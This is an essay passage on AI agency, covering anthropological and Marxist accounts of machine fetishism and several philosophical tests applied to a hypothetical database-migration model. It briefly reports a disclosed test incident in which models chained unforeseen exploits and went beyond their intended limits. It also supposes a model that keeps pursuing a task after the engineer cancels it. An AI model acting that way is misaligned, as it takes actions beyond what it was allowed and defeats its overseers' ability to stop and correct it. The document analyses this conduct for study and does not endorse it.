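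*'Turing Animism' and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) provides a better test. It asks why people attribute something like a soul to language models even when they know better. It offers no new data, but its theory is close to Gell's. On this theory, we interpret other creatures by unconsciously asking what would make *us* behave as they do. We also err on the side of seeing minds, because missing a bear is worse for a hiker than mistaking a boulder for one. Text alone can trigger this response through its timing, turn-taking and apparent confidences.

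The article makes two points about chatbots that Gell could not have drawn from his car. First, developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so the training favours whatever people respond to warmly. The resulting chatbot is endlessly patient but lacks the moods, needs and other commitments that limit a real friend. The article compares this to artificial sweetener. Second, it argues that animist societies, which count some animals, places and things as persons, have rules for dealing with them, while secular users have no rules for dealing with a talking machine.

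The most telling evidence comes from a study that the article cites, in which Laestadius and colleagues analysed Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. One user wrote that their Replika wasn't real, but also that the two of them really loved each other. Gell would have recognised this, as he knew that his feelings about his Toyota, Olly, were absurd and had them anyway. But some users kept going back partly because they were afraid of hurting their Replika, and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. The theory needs changing to account for these users, because they believed the chatbot had a life between conversations, while Gell never supposed that his car thought about him when he was away. Their feelings were also directed at the chatbot itself, rather than through it at the people who built it.

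Gell took dolls as seriously as statues. He says a small girl would not throw her doll out of a lifeboat to save her bossy elder brother. But he also says that even she doesn't think of the doll as an agent in its own right, and that its agency is mainly her own. That is plausible for a doll because the girl supplies both sides of the conversation, but a user of the chatbot Replika supplies only one side.

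The article is less convincing when it claims that knowing the truth gives people little protection. It cites an experiment by Kleinert and colleagues (2026) in which AI was better than people at creating a feeling of closeness, but only when it was labelled as human. Labelling it as AI removed the whole advantage, which suggests that knowing the truth does protect people. The article also doesn't compare users from animist traditions with anyone else, so its suggestion that their customs would protect them is a guess. It states that it assumes Western users and cannot explain why some become attached and others do not.

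Even if the article is right about why people see souls in chatbots, this doesn't tell us what is there. Its author thinks there is only a simulacrum, but the argument would still hold if there were more. The argument does weaken the inference that Gell described. A smile is evidence of friendliness because friendly feelings so often cause smiles. If someone had selected smiles for their effect on customers, we would trust them less, though a shop assistant who has learned to smile may like the customers too. Developers have selected chatbot behavior for its effect on users on an enormous scale, so a user's sense that somebody is there is very weak evidence either way.

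## The charge that machine agency hides human labour and power

A person can be sure that there is nobody inside a chatbot and still be wrong about where its power comes from. Karl Marx accused the Europeans of his day of a similar mistake. In *Capital* (1867), he took the word "fetish", which traders in West Africa had used to mock Africans, and applied it to people who bought and sold ordinary goods and thought themselves free of superstition.

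### The price of a table

Marx gives the example of a table. Its use is easy to understand, since anyone can see that a carpenter shaped the wood to meet a need. Once the table is for sale, though, it also has a value, say forty loaves of bread. Buyers treat this value as a fact about the table, like its weight, but nobody could discover it by examining the wood. It depends on how long tables and bread take to make, how many carpenters and bakers there are, and what everyone else wants. Most of these people never meet. They deal with one another only through the things they exchange, so a relation between people looks like a relation between a table and some bread. Marx called this the fetishism of commodities, where commodities are goods that people make to exchange.

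The table can then seem to have power over its maker. If a factory in another town starts making tables in half the time, the price falls, and a carpenter who has changed nothing can no longer pay the rent. The carpenter may blame the market, which is only other people making, buying and selling. Marx also believed that labour determines value, a theory most economists now reject, but the example does not depend on it.

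Seeing through the illusion doesn't help the carpenter. Hillani points out in *Fetishism* that people in a market cannot demystify anything and can only decide whether to exchange. A Kongo trader who stopped believing in the nail figure Lunkanka was in a similar position, because other people still held him to his oath. But people drove nails into Lunkanka to create a power over themselves, whereas nobody set out to create the price of tables.

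### Keys, coins and water pumps

Alf Hornborg, an anthropologist at Lund University in Sweden, thinks Marxists should have extended this idea to machines. *Alf Hornborg on Technology as Fetish*, from Theory, Culture & Society, summarises his complaint that Marxists, like everyone else, assume machines get their power from their own properties and from human ingenuity. Hornborg had already argued in *Symbolic technologies* that machines' apparent productivity hides an unequal global exchange, in which some people gain labour time and land while others lose them.

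Hornborg (2015), in *The political economy of technofetishism*, compares a key with a coin. A key opens a door because of its shape, whatever anyone thinks of it. A coin can also get someone through a door, but only if the doorkeeper believes it is worth having. Hornborg says that people have delegated agency to both, and that the key works as technology and the coin as magic. But a coin can also work as a key does, as in the vending machine that Dennett and Haugeland described, which responds to a quarter's size and weight.

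Hornborg's example of large-scale magic comes from the Andes. The Inca emperor imported thorny oyster shells from Ecuador and offered them to the gods for rain and good harvests, and his subjects were then obliged to work on his terraces and canals. The user's strength and skill limit what a foot-plough can do, but Hornborg thinks only human credulity limited how much work a shell could set in motion.

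A Californian farmer's water pump, like a key, works whether or not anyone believes in it. But it needs oil, and the farmer's access to oil depends on the rate at which the world market exchanges it for American exports. Hornborg holds that such rates depend on human perceptions, so he calls modern technology "global magic". He similarly doubts that there would have been an Industrial Revolution if plantation owners had paid slaves British wages and land in the Americas had cost as much to rent as land in Britain.

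The comparison with magic fails for what a pump does once it is running. If the price of oil doubles overnight, a pump with a full tank still raises water in the morning, but on Hornborg's own account a shell loses its power when people stop believing in it. Prices do largely decide who can own and run a pump, and Hornborg is right that a history of engineering that leaves out prices cannot explain why some countries have so many more machines than others. But prices are not only a matter of perception, since they also depend on how much oil is in the ground.

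Hornborg later stopped saying that keys and coins have agency of any kind, as the title of Hornborg (2017), *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, makes clear. Hornborg (2021), *Los objetos no tienen deseos* ("Objects don't have desires"), supports this position with an example from Gregory Bateson, who compared kicking a stone with kicking a dog. The stone goes where the kick sends it, but the dog has some choice about how to respond. Hornborg reserves the word "agency" for living things, which can choose in this way. He still grants that money has enormous causal power, so he accepts what we have called causal agency and rejects only the name.

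### Who gains if things can act

Hornborg thinks this dispute over a word matters because blurring the line between subjects, who have purposes, and objects, which don't, protects powerful people. His main example is the American theorist Jane Bennett's account of the 2003 North American blackout. Bennett treated electricity itself as one of the actors and concluded that individuals cannot bear full responsibility for the effects of such systems, and that hesitating before blaming anyone in particular is a virtue. Hornborg compares this to the medieval courts that tried insects for ruining crops. He accepts that complicated technology makes it harder to work out who is responsible, but denies that the power grid could bear any of the responsibility.

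Hornborg has two other worries. The first is that if technology is just another expression of nature's creativity, objecting to it makes as little sense as objecting to the weather. The second is that researchers who study how people and things act together usually look at what is in front of them. Someone who describes a commuter and a phone as a single actor may never ask who mined the phone's metals or what they earned. Hornborg finds it odd that writers who insist that artefacts act say so little about money, which he considers the most powerful artefact.

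Latour called accusations of fetishism barbarous and disrespectful, and said that we are all fetishists. Hornborg replies that Marx also said we are all fetishists, but wanted to expose fetishism to get rid of it.

Latour's defenders have a better answer: saying a thing acts can help explain an event without excusing anyone. Kirchhoff says the main reason to ascribe agency to things is that a new technology is sometimes the source of a distinctive feature of what happens. *Do objects dream of an internet of things* reports the historian Lorraine Daston's related view that we can let things "speak" without projecting intentions onto them. The official investigation of the 2003 blackout shows that explaining what things did is compatible with assigning blame. The investigators traced how the failure spread from line to line, and they also faulted an Ohio power company for, among other things,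 not cutting back its trees. Bennett's advice to hesitate over blame doesn't follow from her description of the grid.

Hillani challenges Hornborg's line between subjects and objects more directly, arguing that the modern division between persons and things is itself a fetish. On this view, both are what they are because of their relations, and treating either as self-sufficient is the mistake Marx described. Hornborg could accept most of this, since he says that imagining machines without global prices is as misleading as imagining organisms without their environments. But dependence on relations doesn't remove the difference between things that can feel and things that can't. A dog that owes its whole character to its breeders and owner still feels a kick, unlike a stone.

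### The AI fetish

In *The AI Fetish*, Levant (2025) argues that enthusiasts and critics of AI both imagine it as an independent force that people must either harness or resist. Enthusiasts expect it to bring abundance, while critics warn that it may take people's jobs or even threaten human existence. Both overlook that AI consists of human knowledge and labour that companies have captured and now direct for profit. Levant applies to AI Marx's joke that a table for sale stands on its head and produces grotesque ideas from its wooden brain. Treating AI as an independent force makes its present course look inevitable, so people stop asking who should own the technology.

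Levant does not think AI is a trick, and criticises people who dismiss it as hype. In the article, Levant praises AI's achievements in biology and weather forecasting and calls for public, democratic control of the technology.

The charge fits some enthusiasts well. When an executive announces that AI "will" transform every office, as if nobody were choosing this, it is fair to ask who is buying the software and why. The charge fits AI's critics less well. Max Tegmark, one of those Levant cites, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for companies to pause the training of their most powerful models. Such a request makes sense only if someone is in charge. A person can also believe that a company made a system from other people's work and still fear that the system will do something the company doesn't want, because the first belief is about how the system came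 to exist and the second is about how it will behave.

Rehak (*AI Narrative Breakdown*, 2025) objects to everyday statements that an AI system has "decided" something. For Rehak, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems get their purposes from outside, and manufacturers and operators adjust them if they fail to serve those purposes. Calling such systems agents therefore "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations" that build, buy and use them.

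*Artificial intelligence*, a survey of anthropological research (Cearns, 2026), gives an example of how this might happen. An Uber driver who gets a good customer may feel "blessed by the algorithm". The company chose the algorithm's goal, but a driver who thinks in terms of blessings may be slower to complain to the company after a bad week. The example doesn't show how often such talk deflects blame, which would take experiments to find out. Cearns also gives a reason not to treat all such talk as a mistake. People who address a chatbot as if it had intentions may be using a familiar kind of relationship to find out what it can do.

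Rehak's argument that AI systems lack agency is weaker than the warning about companies. Rehak says the systems are deterministic apart from randomness that developers build in, but that would not rule out agency on Davidson's account. Being adjustable does not show that a system lacks aims either, since trainers also correct guide dogs, which have aims. Rehak also asserts that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation, but this is an empirical claim that a definition of agency cannot establish.

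Denying that a machine acts can protect a company just as well. The National Rifle Association's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people," puts all the blame on the shooter and none on the gun's manufacturer. An AI company could blame its users in the same way. To find out who is avoiding responsibility, we have to look at what each party knew and could have done, which we can't learn from whether someone says the machine acts.

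### The workers inside the model

The labour that Levant describes goes into a language model at several stages. Millions of people wrote the text used for pretraining, most without knowing it would be used that way. Levant notes that Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use for pretraining, contains billions of pages whose authors neither consented nor were paid.

Other people work on the model directly. To build a filter for violent material, for example, workers read passage after passage and label those that describe violence, and a program learns from the labels to recognise similar passages. Others rate the model's answers for reinforcement learning. If a second model learns to imitate their ratings, a judgement that took a minute can influence answers to questions the rater never saw.

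This work can be badly paid and distressing. Levant cites a January 2023 *Time* investigation, which found that OpenAI relied on workers in Kenya who earned as little as $1.32 an hour to review traumatic material for its safety systems. In August 2026, Cearns still described data labelling as low-paid work that people often call unskilled, done by workers who remain largely invisible.

Levant also counts the mining, water and electricity that AI requires, but one of the comparisons is wrong. Levant says that training GPT-4 took 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough for 50,000 American homes for a year. An average American home uses about ten megawatt-hours a year, so the correct number is closer to 5,000.

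Cearns compares the hidden work behind AI to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that appeared to play chess while a hidden human player operated it. Amazon gave the same name to its website for small paid tasks, many of which involve clicking, sorting and labelling.

The comparison is apt as a comment on who gets the credit, but it would be a misleading account of how a language model works. The player hidden in the Turk saw the board and chose each move. When someone asks a chatbot about a job in another city, no worker in Kenya reads the question. The labellers and raters finished their work long before, and none of them knows what the answer will be. Some services resemble the Turk more closely. Cearns describes clothing subscriptions in which an algorithm makes suggestions and human stylists then adjust what goes into the box.

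### What the labour explains

Levant writes that every parameter of these systems represents knowledge appropriated from people. This is a reasonable, if sweeping, description of a language model. It doesn't fit AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Its engineers worked hard to build it, but they did not supply the moves. The description also doesn't quite fit GraphCast, the Google system that Levant praises for producing a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute. People built the instruments and kept the records that such a system learns from, but the patterns in those records come from the atmosphere.

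Even where the description is right, it doesn't follow that the system has no agency of its own, because people are also products of other people's labour. Levant relies on the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who held that the ability to think is entirely a social product and that a brain cut off from society could not think. Hornborg mentions that many Amazonian peoples see children and artefacts as similar creations that extend the persons who made them.

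Levant can answer that children take part in social life, whereas AI systems remain outside it. Children learn, for instance, to face contradictions and resolve them, while Levant believes that AI systems can only treat a contradiction as an error, because they run on formal logic. This misdescribes language models, which assign probabilities to words and can continue a self-contradictory text as readily as any other. The answer also changes the argument, because whether a system takes part in social life depends on what it does after training. Levant also approvingly cites a proposal to treat language models as participants in groups of people and machines that learn together.

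A complete register of everyone who wrote, labelled or rated material that went into a chatbot, with their wages and instructions, would explain a good deal, including why the chatbot writes fluent English, why it is polite and who should have been paid more. It would not show how the chatbot will answer a question that none of those people considered, such as the one about the job in another city. Someone with the register would still have to ask the chatbot to find out. Levant partly concedes this, writing that abilities such as picking up a new task from a few examples appear in large models without anyone having programmed them, and remain "theoretically unexplained yet empirically undeniable".

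## Whether a learned system can be an agent

To be an agent in the intentional sense, a learned system would have to act for reasons of its own. Giving an answer that none of the people behind it foresaw is not enough, since a pair of dice can also produce a result that nobody foresaw. Whether a system acts for its own reasons is hard to judge from a single piece of advice about a job. But developers now also give models tasks with many steps, and by late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

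Suppose an engineer asks a model to move a company's billing program to a new database without changing anything customers see. The model still only produces text, but another program searches that text for commands, runs them on a computer and adds the results to the text that the model continues. This way the model lists the files, writes a plan, changes the code and runs the tests. Forty tests fail because the new database stores dates differently. The model's first fix breaks the invoices, so it undoes the change and tries another. It keeps notes in a file because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. By evening every test passes, and the engineer, who has spent the day in meetings, reads a summary.

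This model tried a second way to fix the dates. Clay never tries a second way to do anything, which was a good reason to deny that it contributes to a pot as the potter does, but that reason doesn't apply to the model. Whether this makes the model an agent depends on what agency requires. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed that it requires commitment, a certain pattern of behaviour, the right kind of learning, a life to maintain, or recognition by other people.

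### Commitment

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. It starts from the claim that only an agent who makes commitments can be morally responsible. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who hits a friend during an epileptic seizure, because only the deception expresses a commitment.

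To make commitments, an agent must also have original intentionality, so that its thoughts mean something to the agent itself, and be able to regard its actions as its own. For example, someone who promised to return a book can later recognise that they broke the promise. Keshet thinks an agent with these abilities has all the free will needed for responsibility. Unlike Johnson, Keshet doesn't require choices to be undetermined. Keshet concludes that language models have neither ability, so they cannot be responsible for anything.

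The evidence for that last step comes mainly from how the models work. A program usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get different answers. A random draw doesn't make anyone the author of the result, though it may look like choosing. Keshet also argues that models learn only how tokens relate to other tokens. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is broken rather than mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a model's sentences. In Keshet's view, even a model that writes out several solutions and selects the most common one has not weighed them as reasons.

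Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this does little to settle whether the model is an agent. The same question arises when developers turn the randomness off and have the program always take the most probable token.

The description of training is also incomplete. Keshet writes that sampling plays no part in it, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning. If developers have used reinforcement learning to train a model on software tasks, its parameters reflect what happened when a computer ran the code it wrote, so its tokens are connected to something besides other tokens.

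The best objection is that we can't infer a lack of meaning from a description of the machinery. Evolution selected brains for reproduction rather than truth, and a physiologist could describe every cell in a brain without mentioning what the person was thinking. Keshet accepts that original intentionality may have a physical basis. We would still need to know which physical facts give thoughts their meaning, and Keshet deliberately takes no position on that.

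Keshet also points out that a model may tell one user that people ought to keep promises and then help another justify breaking them. This is fair evidence that models lack commitments that last from one conversation to the next. It is weaker evidence that they lack commitments within a single long task, in which the model writes a plan, checks its work against the plan and drops a fix that conflicts with it.

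### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that we can identify agents without asking about minds. On their account, an agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without responding directly to something outside it. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, as when it learns from experience.

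The billing model clearly interacts with the computer. It also works for hours without new instructions, at least if we count it together with the program that runs its commands. Adaptability is less clear, because the model's parameters stay the same all day. But the text it works from does change, including its own notes, and this affects how it does the task.

Floridi and Sanders said that such answers depend on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features of a system an observer takes into account. A program that learns is adaptable at the level of a customer who sees only its behaviour, but not at the level of a programmer who reads the code and sees that it follows a fixed rule for changing itself. So the program could stop being an agent just because someone explained its code to the customer. Floridi and Sanders could accept this, since they think every description adopts some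 level. But we don't think a patient stops being an agent when a neurologist learns how the patient's brain works.

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi later took a similar view of language models, describing them as systems that can act successfully without being intelligent. Barandiaran and Almendros object in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that this kind of view is too generous, because not every output of a system is an action. Reaching for a bicycle, for example, is an action, but being blown into one by the wind is not.

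Floridi and Sanders could answer that the wind example fails their test of autonomy. A river is harder for them to exclude. Its water and bed act on each other, it keeps changing between rainstorms, and the channel it has cut affects how it flows later. If a river meets all three criteria, the criteria describe something closer to causal agency than to acting for reasons.

### The right kind of learning

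The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that whether a system is an agent depends on how its inner states came to control its behaviour. His argument, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), begins with a thermostat. A metal strip inside it bends as the room cools, so its shape indicates the temperature. The strip also switches on the heating, but only because an engineer who knew what the bending indicates connected it to the switch. Any reason for the connection was therefore the engineer's.

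A rat in a cage can learn to press a lever that produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates the light, but at first this state has no particular effect on the rat's movements. As the rat presses the lever and gets food only in the light, the state gradually comes to cause pressing. It gets this role because of what it indicates. If it had indicated the temperature instead, learning would not have connected it to the lever. What the state is about therefore helps explain what the rat does, and the rat's own history made the connection.

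Training a neural network looks rather similar, because it strengthens the connections that improve the score, and these often start from states that carry useful information. But the same is true of a program that learns to label photographs, which hardly anyone would call an agent.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin accepted that both kinds of program meet Dretske's conditions, but argued that only those trained by reinforcement learning are agents. A program's label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, whereas a program that learns chess by playing affects the positions it will face. Its training favours moves for what they lead to, so it may learn to give up a bishop now to win ten moves later. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Butlin added that a system can reasonably count as acting for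 reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search through the consequences of its options.

Pretraining is more like labelling photographs, because the network's predictions don't change the next word in the training text. Reinforcement learning on long software tasks is more like chess, because a command the model gives at one step changes the files it works with at the next, and the score may depend on whether the program works at the end. By Butlin's standard, the billing model therefore has a better claim to agency than a model with pretraining alone, even if both write equally well.

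### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that requires no knowledge of a system's inner states. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock can block a pipe effectively, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm probably would adjust if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

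Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

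Suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that, three times out of four, the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it heads for. The two results swap, and the mouse should now head left, away from where the cheese probably is. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches is choosing a direction because of where that will take it, rather than simply being drawn to the right-hand square.

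The method can also separate goals from means. If its position no longer affected whether it ate, the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice, so the ice matters only as a means. The cheese is a goal because it would still matter to the mouse if nothing followed from eating it.

Kenton and colleagues admit that whether a borderline system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Similarly, reinforcement learning in a different world would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent.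 The finished policy generally isn't, because it stays the same when the world changes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

For the thermostat, this is close to the carrier view, since the designers would do the adapting. It is less close for a learned system, because an automatic procedure makes most of the adjustments without a person deciding on each one.

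Whether we count the training can matter in practice. Tom Everitt, one of the team, and other colleagues had earlier proposed that a recommendation system should aim for the clicks that a model of the user predicts rather than actual clicks. They hoped this would remove the system's incentive to change people's opinions. But developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the records would differ, and so would the user model and the resulting recommendations. By the causal test, the system may therefore still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

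An alternative is to ignore the system's history. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) asks whether someone could consistently interpret a machine as solving a POMDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot observe everything that matters. The drawback is that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it acts. The paper acknowledges that such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

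The finished billing model may still be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, although its fixed parameters seem to rule this out. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), who build on the same definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, point out that language models adapt to the text of a conversation without any change to their parameters. If the engineer mentions that the usual test command now erases the database, a competent model will stop using that command.

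The objection that only the model's input has changed, not its policy, would disqualify people too, since we could describe everything a person would do on hearing any possible piece of news as one fixed policy. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually behave differently if suitably informed, and they remark that natural language makes it easy to inform people. It is now easy to inform a model in the same way, so the billing model passes their test about as well as a human programmer would.

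Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy about means, which is working out how to reach a goal, from autonomy about ends, which is setting one's own goals. The best objection to all these accounts of learning is that a system can have the first without the second. The billing model worked out how to fix the dates, but the engineer chose the goal, and the developers chose what to reward in training. The rat was already hungry before its training, so it had a goal of its own, but the model started with random parameters and had no goal before it was trained.

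Defenders of the model can answer that the rat didn't choose to be hungry either, but this doesn't show that the model has kept any goal from its training. Showing that would require evidence of what the model aims at when nobody has asked it to do anything, or when a request conflicts with its training.

### A life to maintain

Barandiaran and Almendros think that no amount of learning of this kind would make a system an agent. They draw on embodied theories of mind, which hold that thinking depends on having a body and living in an environment. They set three conditions for agency. First, an agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Second, this activity must give it norms of its own, so that some things are good or bad for it. Third, it must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings and regulate that interaction according to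 those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism continually rebuilds its parts and the membrane around them. Sugar is therefore good for it and some other chemicals are poisonous, whatever anyone else thinks. The bacterium also does the swimming itself. By contrast, when a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient gets something they need but isn't the one acting.

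A language model doesn't rebuild itself, and people and machines keep it running. Its training adjusts it to reduce an error that developers defined. It does nothing until someone gives it text to continue. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to remember what he is trying to do. They accept that memory files, tools and planning methods make a model less passive, so that it partly meets the last condition, but they hold that it still fails the other two.

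Their account explains a difference that the others miss, which is whether a system's own mistakes can harm it. A bacterium that swims away from sugar may starve. If a billing model sends out the wrong invoices, the company loses money and the engineer has to deal with the problem, but the model is no worse off.

The comparison with *Memento* partly undermines their argument, though. The film's hero is still an agent, and they say themselves that his notes restore the agency he had lost. The billing model's notes serve a similar purpose, so relying on them can't disqualify it from being an agent.

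It is also not obvious that an agent must maintain itself. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) deliberately don't require agents to be alive or conscious, but they do require that what an agent does reflect its own experience. They reach the opposite verdict on single-celled organisms, which regulate themselves but don't count as agents in this sense, because how one reacts to light seems to depend entirely on its kind, not on anything it has learned as an individual.

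People also pursue goals that do nothing for their survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this by saying that a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through what the person does. For instance, someone who thinks of themselves as a philosopher will struggle to get a sentence right. This is plausible, but it makes the barrier to machine agency lower than it first appeared, because a network of habits need not be made of living cells. Whether a machine is an agent would then depend on whether it has habits that sustain themselves in this way. Barandiaran and Almendros give good reasons to think that current models don't, but they don't prove that a machine couldn't.

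### Recognition by other people

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and that it is a mistake to look for it in the system itself, or in the system and its training, as all the accounts so far do. They borrow a framework from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, in which agency has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability depends on other people, who praise or blame what someone does and treat that person as having rights and duties.

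Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included some form of flexibility, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any part of accountability. He thought an agent who benefits from another's help may owe a favour in return.

They suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame one for a failure, consider it answerable for what it does, or give it a present and expect one back. They thought at least some of these questions would sound absurd, and predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". In their view, the same model can be an agent for one person and not for another. In an experiment they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot treated it as an agent and others did not.

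Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of language. Fenoglio relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. When someone uses a language model, only the person takes on such commitments. People decide whether an answer is correct and are accountable for acting on it, and the answer counts for nothing until someone takes it up. Fenoglio concludes that the model has no standing in this practice, and that a more capable model wouldn't have any either, though people would be more tempted to think it did.

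Fenoglio applies this to an incident that OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026. During a test, models pursuing a narrow benchmark goal chained exploits that nobody had foreseen and went beyond their intended limits before anyone stopped them. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy", because people had set the goal and were accountable for the breach. This reasonably describes who was accountable, but it does not establish what the models were aiming at, which someone trying to prevent another incident would also want to know.

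The view has trouble with agents that nobody holds to account. If a fox digs under a fence unseen, no one praises it, blames it or gives it rights, yet it is plainly trying to get at the hens inside. Barandiaran and Almendros raise a related objection to leaving such matters to social convention, since we need to know what a system is before we can decide how to treat it.

Timaite and Castelle could say that the fox has flexibility without accountability, and so is not an agent in the full sense. Fenoglio could say that it lacks agency "in the normatively relevant sense". Both replies are consistent, but anyone who gives either one concedes that the fox has something that matters and that a rock lacks. We can still ask whether the billing model has it too.

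### One task, several verdicts

The accounts give these verdicts on the billing model.

| Account | What it looks for | Is the billing model an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Keshet | Commitments that mean something to the model itself | No. Only the people involved make commitments |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interaction, autonomy and adaptability | Yes, if the model's notes and the program that runs its commands count as part of it |
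| Dretske and Butlin | Inner states that gained their role through learning, and training that favours actions for what they lead to | Probably, if reinforcement learning trained it on tasks with many steps |
| Kenton and colleagues | A change of policy when actions have different effects | The training process is. The running model is too, if adapting to new information counts |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Self-maintenance, norms of its own and being the source of its interactions | No. It partly meets the last condition but fails the others |
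| Timaite and Castelle; Fenoglio | Other people holding it to account | No, as long as the engineer and the companies have to answer for the result |

### Claims that models are not agents yet

Some of the negative verdicts are about models at the time of writing. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil wrote in 2024 that language models "are not agents yet". Barandiaran and Almendros, citing tests published between 2023 and 2025, said that models scored far below people on tasks that require acting over many steps. In 2025, Miehling and colleagues described models as significantly limited, especially on longer tasks.

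These claims about performance are out of date for software, where models now often complete a day's work. Barandiaran and Almendros left open whether models could at least operate as if they were agents, and in programming models now can. But their main argument doesn't depend on performance, since a model could write perfect software and still have no life to maintain.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's main reason, which is also not about skill, is that an agent develops new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. What an agent does, they argue, depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on the ways it can act and on its environment. A capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack open food with a stone may develop a new goal and try to crack open every object it finds. The systems of 2024 did nothing like this outside simulations. One of them, Coscientist, could search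 the web for the right conditions and then carry out a chemical reaction in a real laboratory, but someone had to tell it which reaction to perform.

The closest thing van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found was a simulated village in which language models controlled the characters. Each character began with a short description, such as a pharmacist who loves to help people, and then built up memories that affected its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could count as genuine agents within the simulation, although the researchers who built the village said the characters were not genuine agents.

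The billing model meets part of this standard. It sets itself smaller goals, such as finding out how the new database stores dates, and its notes give it a history for the day. If the engineer deletes the notes and starts a new task, nothing from that day will affect what the model does next. A system that carried its notes from one job to another would come closer to meeting the standard, but it would also need to develop goals that lasted beyond those jobs, as the monkey stayed interested in cracking things after its first meal.

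Timaite and Castelle's prediction about 2025 is harder to check, because it concerns how people treat AI systems rather than what the systems can do. Companies sell AI agents and engineers use them, but if the billing program fails, customers will complain to the company, not to the model.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Floridi calls language models agency without intelligence, while Barandiaran, at the symposium that Facal reports, suggested calling them intelligence without agency. If they set both words aside, they could probably agree that a model can complete complicated tasks, that it isn't alive and that it doesn't maintain itself. Most of their dispute is about which of these facts should determine whether something is called an agent. The same is true of the bacterium, since van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't deny that it feeds itself and Barandiaran doesn't claim that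 it learns as a monkey does.

Specifying which kind of agency we mean helps in disputes like these. At the same symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three levels. Minimal agency is adaptive behaviour directed at a goal. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them. Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle, is an agent with low levels of these capacities. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. The billing model would rank much higher than either on planning, but not on choosing its own goals.

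Other disagreements would remain even if the vocabulary changed. Anandi Hattiangadi, another speaker, said that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in language. Butlin's argument implies that some systems trained by reinforcement learning could act for reasons. They can't both be right about a model trained this way that searches through the consequences of its actions. Researchers can at least look for evidence, for example by altering an inner state that seems to represent the date format and checking whether the model changes its code accordingly.

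Whether success or failure matters to a model is also a question of fact, but nobody knows how to test it. We can easily observe whether anyone holds a model to account, but that is a fact about courts, companies and customers rather than about the model.

The most useful evidence on whether learned systems merely carry their designers' intentions would be about goals. Suppose an engineer asks a model to move a system to a new database, then cancels the move halfway through. If the model stops and turns to its next task, the engineer's goal can explain its work, however inventive that work was. If the model keeps looking for ways to finish the move, the engineer's goal no longer explains what it is doing.

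## How far training puts designers' intentions into a model

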